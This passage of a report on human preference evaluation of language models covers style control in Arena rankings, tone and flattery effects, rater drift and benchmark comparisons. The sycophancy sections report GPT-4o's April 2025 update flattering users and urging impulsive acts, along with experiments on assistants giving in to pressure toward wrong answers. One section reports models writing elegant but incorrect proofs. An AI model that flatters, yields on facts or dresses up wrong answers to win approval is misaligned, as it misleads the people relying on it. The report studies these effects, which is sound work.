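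Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, found a related difference in ordinary written proofs. They asked three models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* and compared their proofs with those in a classic English translation. In three runs, Claude Opus 4.6 made 26 errors in 1,395 proofs and corrected all of them when it tried again. The study's checks detected no errors from the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Since nearly all the proofs were correct, the main remaining difference was style. The human proofs averaged 314 words, and the models' averages ranged from 375 for Astra to 702 for Fable. About 40% of the AI proofs' references were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human proofs, which relied more on theorems Euclid had already proved.

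Part of this difference comes from the instructions, which required the models to list everything they used, while Euclid left many basic assumptions unstated. About two-thirds of the Opus proofs followed essentially the same path as the human ones, with more or less detail. A longer proof that starts from first principles may be easier for a beginner. A blind preference test could show whether readers find these proofs worse, but neither Li and colleagues nor Aryal ran one.

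Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) provide a useful design for such a test in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, although they used programs and AI judges instead of human votes. They compared solutions to 382 competition problems on qualities such as conciseness and simplicity, but only when both solutions were correct. They had found that models often write elegant but incorrect proofs when they can't solve a problem, so weaker models would otherwise have earned credit for such proofs. Correct proofs still differed greatly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary.

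Petrov and colleagues don't assume the shortest proof is best, because experts can supply missing steps and students may not be able to. A human test would therefore also need to report who the readers were. It could measure understanding more directly by asking them to explain the main idea or apply it to another problem. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed an open letter arguing that the primary goal of solving problems is "conceptual understanding and insight". A reader's preference is some evidence of such understanding, though people can feel they understand a proof when they don't.

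### How much does a preference add?

If a checklist could predict what people like, evaluators would need fewer votes. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how far checklists can go. They gathered 2.8 million texts that people had already judged in ordinary life, for example by upvoting a story, accepting an answer on a mathematics forum or adding a proposed change to a software project. They then trained three kinds of model to predict those judgments:

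- The first used only checks that a program can run, such as whether a code change breaks an existing test.
- The second added criteria that people can put into words, such as whether an argument is brief and clear, and an AI judge applied them.
- The third also read the text itself and learned from past judgments.

If the third model predicts better than the second, people share some preference that the written criteria miss. For upvotes on short stories, the second model ranked a popular story above an unpopular one 66.5% of the time and the third did so 79.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The written criteria therefore captured 16.5 of the 29.2 points above chance, or 57% of the predictable preference.

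Across several measures of success, the share that the written criteria missed was about 34–39% in creative writing, 8–28% in coding and 8–26% in mathematics. It was largest for votes by a broad community, which most resemble judgments on Arena, and smaller for expert selections. It was zero for lists of the best stories. The fields studied did not include data analysis.

The votes were not blind, because forum readers can see who wrote an answer and how many votes it already has. Spangher and colleagues tried to remove these influences, but some may remain. Better written criteria could also reduce the missing share, though the researchers estimated that they had found nearly all the useful ones.

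On the mathematics forum, programs that checked correctness were hardly better than chance at predicting which answers people accepted. The people asking may still have cared about mistakes, because if most of the answers were correct, correctness could not distinguish the accepted ones from the rest.

Votes add the most in writing, where they are the main evidence of quality and it is essential to know who voted. In coding and mathematics, they are most useful after tests, answer keys or proof checkers have removed the answers that fail, because people can then choose between two that both work. Votes on data analyses are the easiest to misuse. They show which report users found clearer and more complete, but the users who most need to know whether the statistics are right are often the least able to check them.

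## What sways raters besides accuracy?

Some factors influence votes in every kind of task. *DSArena*'s users tended to pick reports with more figures, and Microsoft AI's raters liked the style of MAI-Thinking-1 even though it was no more factual than its rivals. Length, layout, tone and agreement with the reader can all win votes, and voters differ in how much they care about each.

### Ranking models with style held equal

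In 2024, people wondered why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high on Arena and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group behind the site, introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + c₁ × length + c₂ × headings + c₃ × lists + c₄ × bold text

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Each style term measures how far the two answers differ, as a share of their total:

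(amount in A − amount in B) ÷ (amount in A + amount in B)

This gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then rescales the differences so that the four coefficients are comparable.

The site estimates the strengths and the coefficients together from the same votes. It then ranks the models by strength alone, which predicts which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. The method works because length varies from prompt to prompt. If model A does better against model B on prompts where A's answer is unusually long, the calculation attributes the improvement to length rather than to A's strength.

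Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and no other feature had one above 0.031. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models, while an answer with one standard deviation more bold text would win 50.5%. If model A beats model B in 60% of votes with answers that are typically one standard deviation longer, its log-odds of winning are 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, which corresponds to a 54% win rate at equal length.

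It is uncertain how much length and formatting each sway raters, because longer responses tend to have more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

### How far did the rankings move?

The top model stayed first, but some small models fell a long way. Ranks can be tied.

| Model | All prompts, before and after | Hard prompts, before and after |
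|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS lists Llama among the models that rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and gained one place on hard prompts. Claude 3 Opus gained mainly from adjusting for formatting, which alone would have moved it to eighth, while adjusting for length alone would have moved it only to 14th.

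Rankings have shifted more on Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. In July 2026, switching on the site's style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 decisive French votes from the site. They measured each answer as it stood when the user voted, and added readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary to the usual style terms. Controlling for all of these moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

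Varied vocabulary was the trait most consistently linked with winning. Between evenly matched models, an answer whose vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied than its rival's won about 54% of the time. The corresponding figures were 52.6% for bold text and 52% for length. An answer with a more varied vocabulary may just contain more technical terms, so it isn't necessarily better written.

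### Cheerful answers win more votes

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emotional tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted models' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive, ignoring what the user had written. The researchers added these tones and a count of emojis to the formula. Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

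Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative answers also beat negative ones, 65% of the time. Arena suggests that some of these wins came when users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them and so wanted an insulting answer.

Those win rates exaggerate the effect of tone because they aren't adjusted for answer length or for which models wrote the answers. In the full formula, the coefficient for length was 0.24, every tone coefficient was below 0.05, and the emoji coefficient was close to zero.

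Tone can also correlate with quality. In LMArena's example of a negative tone, a user asks how many sisters Sally has if each of her three brothers has two sisters. The answer opens with a remark that the user didn't need to say Sally was a girl, then gives the number of sisters as seven, when the correct number is one. A voter who rejected this answer could have disliked the tone or noticed the mistake.

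### Is good formatting part of quality?

Style control tries to remove the advantage of length and formatting, but headings help readers find their place in a long explanation, and a longer answer may contain a step that the shorter one lacks. LMSYS acknowledges this problem. A model that reasons step by step may write more and also be right more often, and style control would then subtract some of its real advantage.

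The French votes suggest that formatting helps most when it suits the task. Between evenly matched models, code blocks raised an answer's chance of winning to about 53% on coding prompts and lowered it to 48% on writing prompts. Bold text had no detectable benefit in translations. These comparisons are exploratory, because simple keyword rules sorted the prompts and left about a third unclassified.

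Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. When the formula included only the formatting terms, the answer with more bold text won about 56.5% of the time after a single request and 52% after several. Perhaps people who read more rely less on a quick visual impression. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

If formatting were only a distraction, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to other measures of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this on 38 models that also had scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many automated benchmarks. The rank correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking and 0.70 after the formatting adjustment, a difference that chance could easily explain. With every style feature held equal, it was 0.64. The adjustment has therefore not been shown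 to make the ranking a better measure of ability.

Researchers could learn more about the effect of formatting by showing people the same content in two formats. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a very small test in which two annotators each judged 30 pairs of answers, one formatted and one in plain prose. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time overall, but one of them chose it in only 14 of 30 pairs. The result is compatible with anything from a slight dislike of formatting to a strong preference for it.

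Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and the adjusted rankings. The raw ranking is useful for choosing a chatbot whose answers people will read unaltered. The adjusted ranking is more relevant to a company whose software strips out formatting and limits the length of answers.

### Do raters notice errors?

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, using Arena votes from 2023. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate about 5,200 pairs of answers on 29 properties, such as friendliness, length and number of errors. They then estimated how often people would choose an answer that was better on one property and equal on all the others.

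| Advantage of one answer | Chosen by people | Chosen by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Fewer minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |

People reacted to severe errors but hardly at all to smaller ones. When their request expressed an opinion, they favored support for that opinion over any other property. They also disliked answers that admitted the model's limits, particularly when the request was unsafe and the admission probably came with a refusal.

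The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is unfair to the human voters because GPT-4 Turbo also labeled the errors. Four of the researchers checked its labels and agreed with 85% of them. Wrong labels would make people look less sensitive to errors than they were.

The models in those votes are long obsolete, but later voters missed errors too. In Arena's 2025 votes on mathematics, when only one answer was correct, people chose it 74% of the time. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers were longer than rejected ones, and preference was negatively associated with ratings of qualities critical to safety.

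### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. It became a public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more flattering and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

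The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results suggested that people liked the update, though OpenAI doesn't report any figures or which of these signals favored it.

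Some of OpenAI's expert testers disagreed, saying the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company chose to trust the favorable numbers over a few people's impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then judged it partly by thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would do well whether or not its answers had improved. A larger A/B test would not necessarily have helped, because it would only have measured users' approval more precisely. The same doubt applies to xAI's test of Grok 4.1 on live users, since a win rate doesn't show why users preferred one response to another.

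OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

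OpenAI then promised to change how it approves new versions:

- Problems with honesty, reliability or personality can now block a launch even if the A/B test looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the review before release.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision, and some versions will first go to volunteers.
- The company will announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

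### How much flattery do people want?

Later experiments confirm that people tend to approve of agreeable answers, up to a point. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a less sycophantic model's. They also trusted it more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. The results were similar whether people imagined the conversation or had a real one.

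In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave each of about 400 people one of four assistants, all built on GPT-5.4 mini. One assistant had no special instructions, another had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and the other two had instructions to be mildly or strongly agreeable. Half the participants discussed topics such as a four-day working week, and the other half got advice on emails they had written.

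In a separate automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each assistant to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first assistant ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly agreeable one 9%. Yet people who discussed topics with the accuracy-first assistant rated it lowest. Their satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary assistant, and they found it less respectful.

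The participants never saw the questions from the accuracy test, so they were not choosing wrong answers over right ones. The instructions changed the assistants' warmth as well as their readiness to agree, so a model that disagreed kindly might have done better.

The two agreeable assistants scored no better than the ordinary one despite their extra flattery, perhaps because the ordinary one was already so agreeable. It sided with users' stated views on 72–80% of two-option questions, where a model that ignored those views would average about 50%. The emails were also about equally good with all four assistants.

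Too much praise can reduce trust. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, gave about 1,000 people descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by a reply at one of five levels from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence rose with moderate support and fell when the praise became excessive. But the participants read about conflicts that weren't their own, and people may be less suspicious of praise for themselves.

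### HUMAINE: choosing the voters

HUMAINE is a continuing study by Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants. It selects its voters, whereas public voting sites accept anyone who visits. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the study's design and its results from 23,404 people and 28 models.

The researchers recruited people in Britain and the United States from 22 overlapping groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, the participant picked a winner or declared a tie on four qualities: task performance, communication style, flow of the conversation, and trust and safety. Participants were also asked to pick an overall winner. The researchers weighted the results to match census data.

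Raters found the overall choice easy, calling a tie 10% of the time, but they called a tie on trust and safety 65% of the time. Most conversations probably gave them little reason to think about safety, so this result doesn't show that the models were equally safe.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which uses data up to June 2026, gives another estimate of the effect of flattery. AI models scored the conversations for flattery, length and how well the answers served the user's goal. Between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation more flattering won about 53% of the time, while an answer that served the goal better won 56%. Answers with suitably cautious claims won only 48% of the time, which fits raters' dislike of admitted limits in the 2023 votes.

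Before Prolific accounted for each model's strength, the advantage of flattery looked larger, at 57%. This implies that the models that won more often also tended to flatter more. Prolific instead attributes the larger figure to weak models that flatter a lot, but if weak models were the main flatterers, their losses would have made flattery look less effective.

The rankings before and after adjusting for flattery, length and unsupported confidence were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.99. But a 53% advantage can still matter in training, where a model learns from many votes with the same slight bias.

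Longer answers did not win in HUMAINE, unlike on Arena and Compar:IA. Current models write at length by default, so extra words may now add little. In the French votes, the longer answer won about 59% of the time when both were short, but only 51.5% when answers were already long. HUMAINE's calculation also differs from the other two, which could explain part of the gap.

### Do different groups prefer different models?

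Raters' age made the largest difference to the rankings. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older people also called more ties, at 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

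Some of this movement is chance, because each group made roughly 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons and a typical model appeared in fewer than 200 of them. But the ethnic and political groups were about the same size, and their rankings moved much less, so the age difference is probably real. It is less certain whether ethnicity or politics affects rankings more. An earlier release, Prolific's *HUMAINE*, found more disagreement between ethnic groups than between political ones.

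*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found that different groups of voters can prefer opposite models in the same pair. In its HUMAINE data, however, the smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 votes on 15 models, or about 13 votes for each of the 105 possible pairs if spread evenly. With so few votes per pair, chance could reverse many close results.

Prolific's later report concludes that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. That figure comes from how much people wrote in their comments, not which model they preferred, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the finding on age. A separate analysis found that demographics were also nearly unrelated to how people weighed the four qualities.

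A small difference between groups can also move a model many places in a ranking while barely helping to predict anyone's vote. Suppose young people choose a model 52% of the time against average opponents and older people choose it 48% of the time. Knowing a voter's age would raise the accuracy of guessing their vote only from 50% to 52%. But the gap between the groups equals about 28 points on Arena's scale, nearly the distance between third and 30th place in November 2026.

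### Why is one person's vote so hard to predict?

Prolific tried to predict which model each person would choose, using only the conversation. Its programs used length, structure, flattery and AI ratings of quality, and were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a rater's earlier reasoning raised accuracy by about one percentage point. The researchers also asked a language model to explain people's choices and turned its explanations into new measures. When they scored the answers on these measures without revealing the winner, the predictions got slightly worse.

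Whether 66% is a poor result depends on how often people agree with each other. When two of *GDPval*'s experts saw the same pair, they made the same choice 71% of the time. At that rate, even a program given the exact share of people who prefer each answer would predict one person's choice only 71–82% of the time. The general readers in the study of literary excerpts agreed 55% of the time, which puts the limit between 55% and 66%. HUMAINE can't measure agreement this way because its participants hold their own conversations and rarely judge the same answers.

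Prolific cites another statistic as support for a natural limit. One underlying factor, a general liking for one model, explains 65% of the variation in people's five ratings, and the company thinks the match with the 66% accuracy is probably not a coincidence. It may well be, because the two percentages measure different things. The share of variation explained starts at zero and describes how the ratings relate to each other, while accuracy in guessing between two options starts at 50%, the level expected by chance.

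People are more consistent in how they decide. In about 42% of decisive votes, nearly all the ratings favored the winner. In 41%, one or more qualities decided the vote and the rest were tied. In the remaining 17%, the person chose a model despite rating it worse on at least one quality. Someone who showed one pattern of ratings was 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again.

Prolific has not yet asked the same people to judge the same comparisons twice. Such a test would show how much of the unpredictable third comes from lasting personal taste and how much from people changing their minds.

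## Can verdicts on a version be compared across months?

People often complain that an AI model has become worse since its release. The company may have changed the model, or the software around it, without changing the name. People may also be asking harder questions or have become harder to please. Any of these changes could lower ratings, so an evaluator can't compare this month's verdicts with last year's without finding out which occurred.

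### When the product really did change

In spring 2026, many users complained about Claude. A senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote that it could no longer be trusted with complex engineering, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products:

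- From March 4 to April 7, Claude Code used medium reasoning effort by default instead of high.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made it forgetful and repetitive.
- From April 16 to April 20, a standing instruction limited most final answers to 100 words. When Anthropic investigated, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

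Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Two people judging Opus 4.6 could therefore have had different experiences of it.

Faulty servers can also worsen the answers of an unchanged version. In August 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers, although the model itself had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that one of them affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 during the worst hour. Users' complaints were justified this time, but Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, and that Anthropic has said it doesn't alter a released model without changing its version number. In both years, Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

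Companies also replace the model behind a name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. To measure how much answers vary by chance, the researchers gave each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice. The March version changed 2.8% of its answers and the June version changed 7.0%, while 27% of answers differed between the two versions.

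These results show that the models behaved differently, but not that GPT-4 had lost ability. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first draft, pointed out that every number in the original test was prime. It also tested numbers that were not prime, and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". The revised paper included 500 numbers that were not prime, but many were easy to recognize. A model that answered "prime" unless the last digit ruled it out would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as the March version.

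The coding results depend even more on how the answers are used. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version surrounded its code with formatting marks. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52% in March. Someone reading the answers in a chat window might therefore have preferred the June version, even though most of its programs would have failed if a company had fed them straight into its software.

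Newer models have changed in this way too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that a provider can point an API name at an updated version without changing the name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-5's behavior under the same API name in August and October 2025 and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between those dates, so a difference in testing methods is less likely to explain the reversal.

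### Bringing an old GPT-4 back

On June 27, 2023, the GPT-4 API switched from the March version to the June version, and Arena at first combined the votes for both. When Chiang and colleagues separated them, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies that the March version would beat the June version about 57% of the time.

However, people had judged the two versions in different months, and the March version had never been compared with models added after its removal. Arena therefore put it back online to collect new votes, including direct comparisons with its successor. After about 1,000 new votes, the March version was still doing well, so its high score was probably not just due to when people judged it.

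### The same models, judged more harshly

Willison (2023) suspected that people were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws because the novelty had worn off. Testing this requires models that stay the same while people keep judging them blind. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found such models in Arena's public records.

The researchers analyzed 1,260,967 blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Every vote compared two fixed versions, either dated releases such as gpt-4-0613 or open-weight models whose files had not changed. They excluded names that could point to a changing model. They measured how votes on each pair changed over time, so that the arrival of better or worse models could not affect the result.

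For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 2.1. The average share over the whole period was 17.1%. In a simpler comparison of the 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, the share rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The models on Arena improved greatly during this time. A typical model from the end of the period would be expected to score about 78% against one from the beginning. Even so, voters rejected both answers almost as often at the start (19.4% of all battles in May 2023) as at the end (20.6% in August 2024), because they had become harsher by roughly enough to offset the improvement.

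Voters who did choose a winner were more consistent. In 2024, when they cast 92% of the votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. The 95% interval for its total change over those months was −1.9 to 1.9 points. The 2023 evidence is less reassuring, because the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes. The 2024 figure also averages many pairs of models, so some pairs could have moved in opposite directions.

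### Did the judges change, or the questions?

Chen, Zheng and Zhu repeated the calculation in ways designed to rule out other explanations.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in points |
|---|---|
| All votes on pairs of fixed versions | 1.71 |
| Same voter, seen over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter and same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |
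| Adjusted for prompt language, coding, mathematics and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single request | 1.30 |
| Models whose answer length stayed stable | 1.16 |
| Within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |

Individual voters became harsher, so fussier people joining the site cannot have been the only cause. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote, perhaps because they had already used better AI elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one battle did not make voters harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rise gradually.

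The evidence about individual voters is imperfect because Arena's records identify them by network address. People in the same office can look like one voter, and one person can look like several. People who joined later may also have differed from earlier voters in more than their experience of AI.

The researchers tested the effect of the website with the public history of its code, which contained 56 changes to the voting page. The rise continued between changes, and the jumps at the 11 largest changes were no bigger on average than those on other dates. Stable answer lengths are some evidence that the models ran the same way throughout, but a server bug can make answers worse without changing their length.

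A shift toward harder questions is the most difficult explanation to rule out, because the records don't include the prompts' text. They do include labels, such as whether a prompt was complex or needed specialized knowledge, and adjusting for these barely changed the result. But the recorded features of prompts and conversations explained only 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair.

The researchers calculated how much unrecorded prompt features would have to matter to explain the whole rise. If those features were as closely linked to the date as the recorded ones, prompts would have to explain about 23% of the variation, 12 times as much as the recorded features do. This is possible, since it only requires a typical prompt's chance of a "both are bad" vote to differ from the average by about 18 percentage points. Nearly every model fails at some requests, and almost none fail at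 others. Harder prompts could therefore explain more of the rise than the table suggests, although the clear rise on easy prompts makes them less likely to explain all of it.

Even if the judges changed, the votes don't show whether they demanded better answers or read more carefully and noticed more mistakes. The data also end in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1-preview, so they don't show whether standards have kept rising at the same rate. The study also doesn't show that later complaints were mistaken, and Claude Code's users were right in spring 2026 that something had changed.

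### Why marks drift more than choices

A "both are bad" vote, like a mark out of ten, depends on how strict the voter is. If voters become stricter over time, these absolute judgments drift, but choices between A and B need not, because they don't depend on strictness.

Researchers who study computer-generated speech, often by asking listeners to score voices from 1 to 5, have seen the same difference. In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) collected new scores for old recordings from tests dating back to 2008. Within each earlier test, the old and new scores correlated at 0.91 to 0.99, so the voices kept nearly the same order. The scores themselves typically shifted by 0.09 to 0.77 points. Both the listeners and the set of competing voices had changed, so this experiment can't separate their effects.

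A repeat of a 2013 listening test provides more direct evidence that a voice's mark depends on whether better or worse voices are in the same test (ADAPT Centre, *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*). Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, therefore advise researchers to include rival systems in their own test instead of quoting marks from other papers.

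A change in absolute standards can still affect a ranking if the site counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose the stronger of two models always wins two-thirds of decisive votes (those that pick a winner) and 19% of all votes are ordinary ties. If "both are bad" rises from 15.5% to 23.3% of votes, as it did in the 14 pairs, the gap between the models shrinks from about 77 points to 68 on Arena's scale. An evaluator comparing gaps from different years should therefore also calculate them from decisive votes alone.

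### Comparing versions fairly over time

An evaluator first has to record the dated version, its settings, the service that ran it and the dates of the votes. Names like "Claude" or "GPT-4" are too vague, and the Claude Code complaints show that even "Opus 4.6" can be too vague.

To find out whether a new version is better than last year's, the evaluator should run both now, with the same prompts and raters. If raters' standards have risen, comparing the new version's marks with the old version's original marks would put the new version at a disadvantage.

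Fixed reference models let an evaluator follow absolute ratings over time, for example to check whether customers still find a product acceptable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested the method on 18 models, whose "both are bad" shares rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. For each model, they estimated the monthly changes from pairs that did not include that model and subtracted them, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. Harder prompts would also affect every model, so this doesn't prove that the judges had changed, but the correction works in either case.

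Suppose a product's "both are bad" share rises from 15% in January to 22% in June, while the share for reference pairs rises from 17% to 23%. Subtracting the six-point rise shared by all the models leaves a one-point rise for the product itself. If each of the four percentages comes from 1,000 independent votes, the 95% interval for that difference is about ±5 points, so a small reference set isn't enough to detect a slight decline.

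Reference models still receive new prompts, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest that saved prompts and answers would be a stricter reference. A laboratory that saves both when it releases a version can later test each explanation for a complaint separately:

| Later test | Likely cause of a worse result |
|---|---|
| Raters choose blind between the saved answers and the product's new answers to the same prompts | The product changed |
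| Raters mark the saved answers again on the original scale | The judges changed |
| Raters mark the fixed version's answers to a mixture of old and new prompts | The new prompts are harder |

Saved answers also remain available after a company retires the model, though questions about current events make poor references because their correct answers change.

Correcting ratings for rising standards is not always appropriate. If customers now need more from an assistant, an answer that satisfied them two years ago may no longer be good enough, and the company needs to know that. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore recommend publishing the current rating alongside the corrected one.

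## How do preference results compare with automated benchmarks and AI judges?

Raters slightly preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Sonnet scores higher on most of the automated benchmarks that Microsoft AI lists for both models. Of the 18 benchmarks, Sonnet leads on ten, MAI-Thinking-1 leads on five, and the two tie on three.

| Benchmark | What it tests | MAI-Thinking-1 | Sonnet 4.6 |
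|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 84.2 | 89.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to real software projects | 73.5 | 79.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 46.0 | 59.1 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97.0 | 95.6 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 69 | 50 |

The choice of prompts explains part of the disagreement. Microsoft AI removed requests that needed a coding environment or outside tools, so the raters never saw the kind of work where Sonnet had its largest leads. Copilot users also rarely ask graduate-level physics questions.

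The raters also considered qualities that none of these five benchmarks measures, favoring MAI-Thinking-1 for its concision and style. Both models may often answer everyday questions correctly, leaving raters to choose based on style. Conversely, the raters noticed no difference in how well the two models followed instructions, even though MAI-Thinking-1 led IFBench by 19 points.

The simplest explanation is that the preference may not exist, since chance would produce a lead that large in about one test in seven. Some of the benchmark leads are uncertain too. Sonnet's 5.7-point lead on GPQA Diamond amounts to about 11 of 198 questions, and its 95% interval is ±6.6 points if the two scores are treated as independent. On SWE-Bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, the interval is ±5.2 points, so the 6.1-point gap is just significant. However, Microsoft AI copied Sonnet's scores on both benchmarks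 from Anthropic's published figures, so the two companies may have run the tests differently.

Human preferences and benchmark scores agreed when the votes were clearer. Raters preferred Claude Opus 4.6 to MAI-Thinking-1, and Opus also scored higher on all five science, mathematics and coding benchmarks for which Microsoft AI lists both models.

### Do benchmark scores predict votes?

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, compared 160 benchmark scores with the judgments of 2,104 paid raters. The raters compared four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 on about 11,300 single requests and 2,100 longer conversations. At least three people judged each pair of responses. Models that did better on most benchmarks also got higher human ratings. But for safety and adversarial prompts, higher benchmark scores went with lower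 human ratings, and for open questions and help with language, there was no clear link.

Four models are too few to support much of this. They came from one family and differed mainly in size, so almost anything that improves with size would correlate with the votes. With four models, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. Two unrelated measures would put four models in the same order one time in 24. The study calculated 8,800 correlations, one for each pairing of a benchmark with a kind of human evaluation, so about 370 pairings would give identical orders by chance alone. Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted each model's human scores from the other three models' results with good accuracy, but they warn readers not to over-interpret this.

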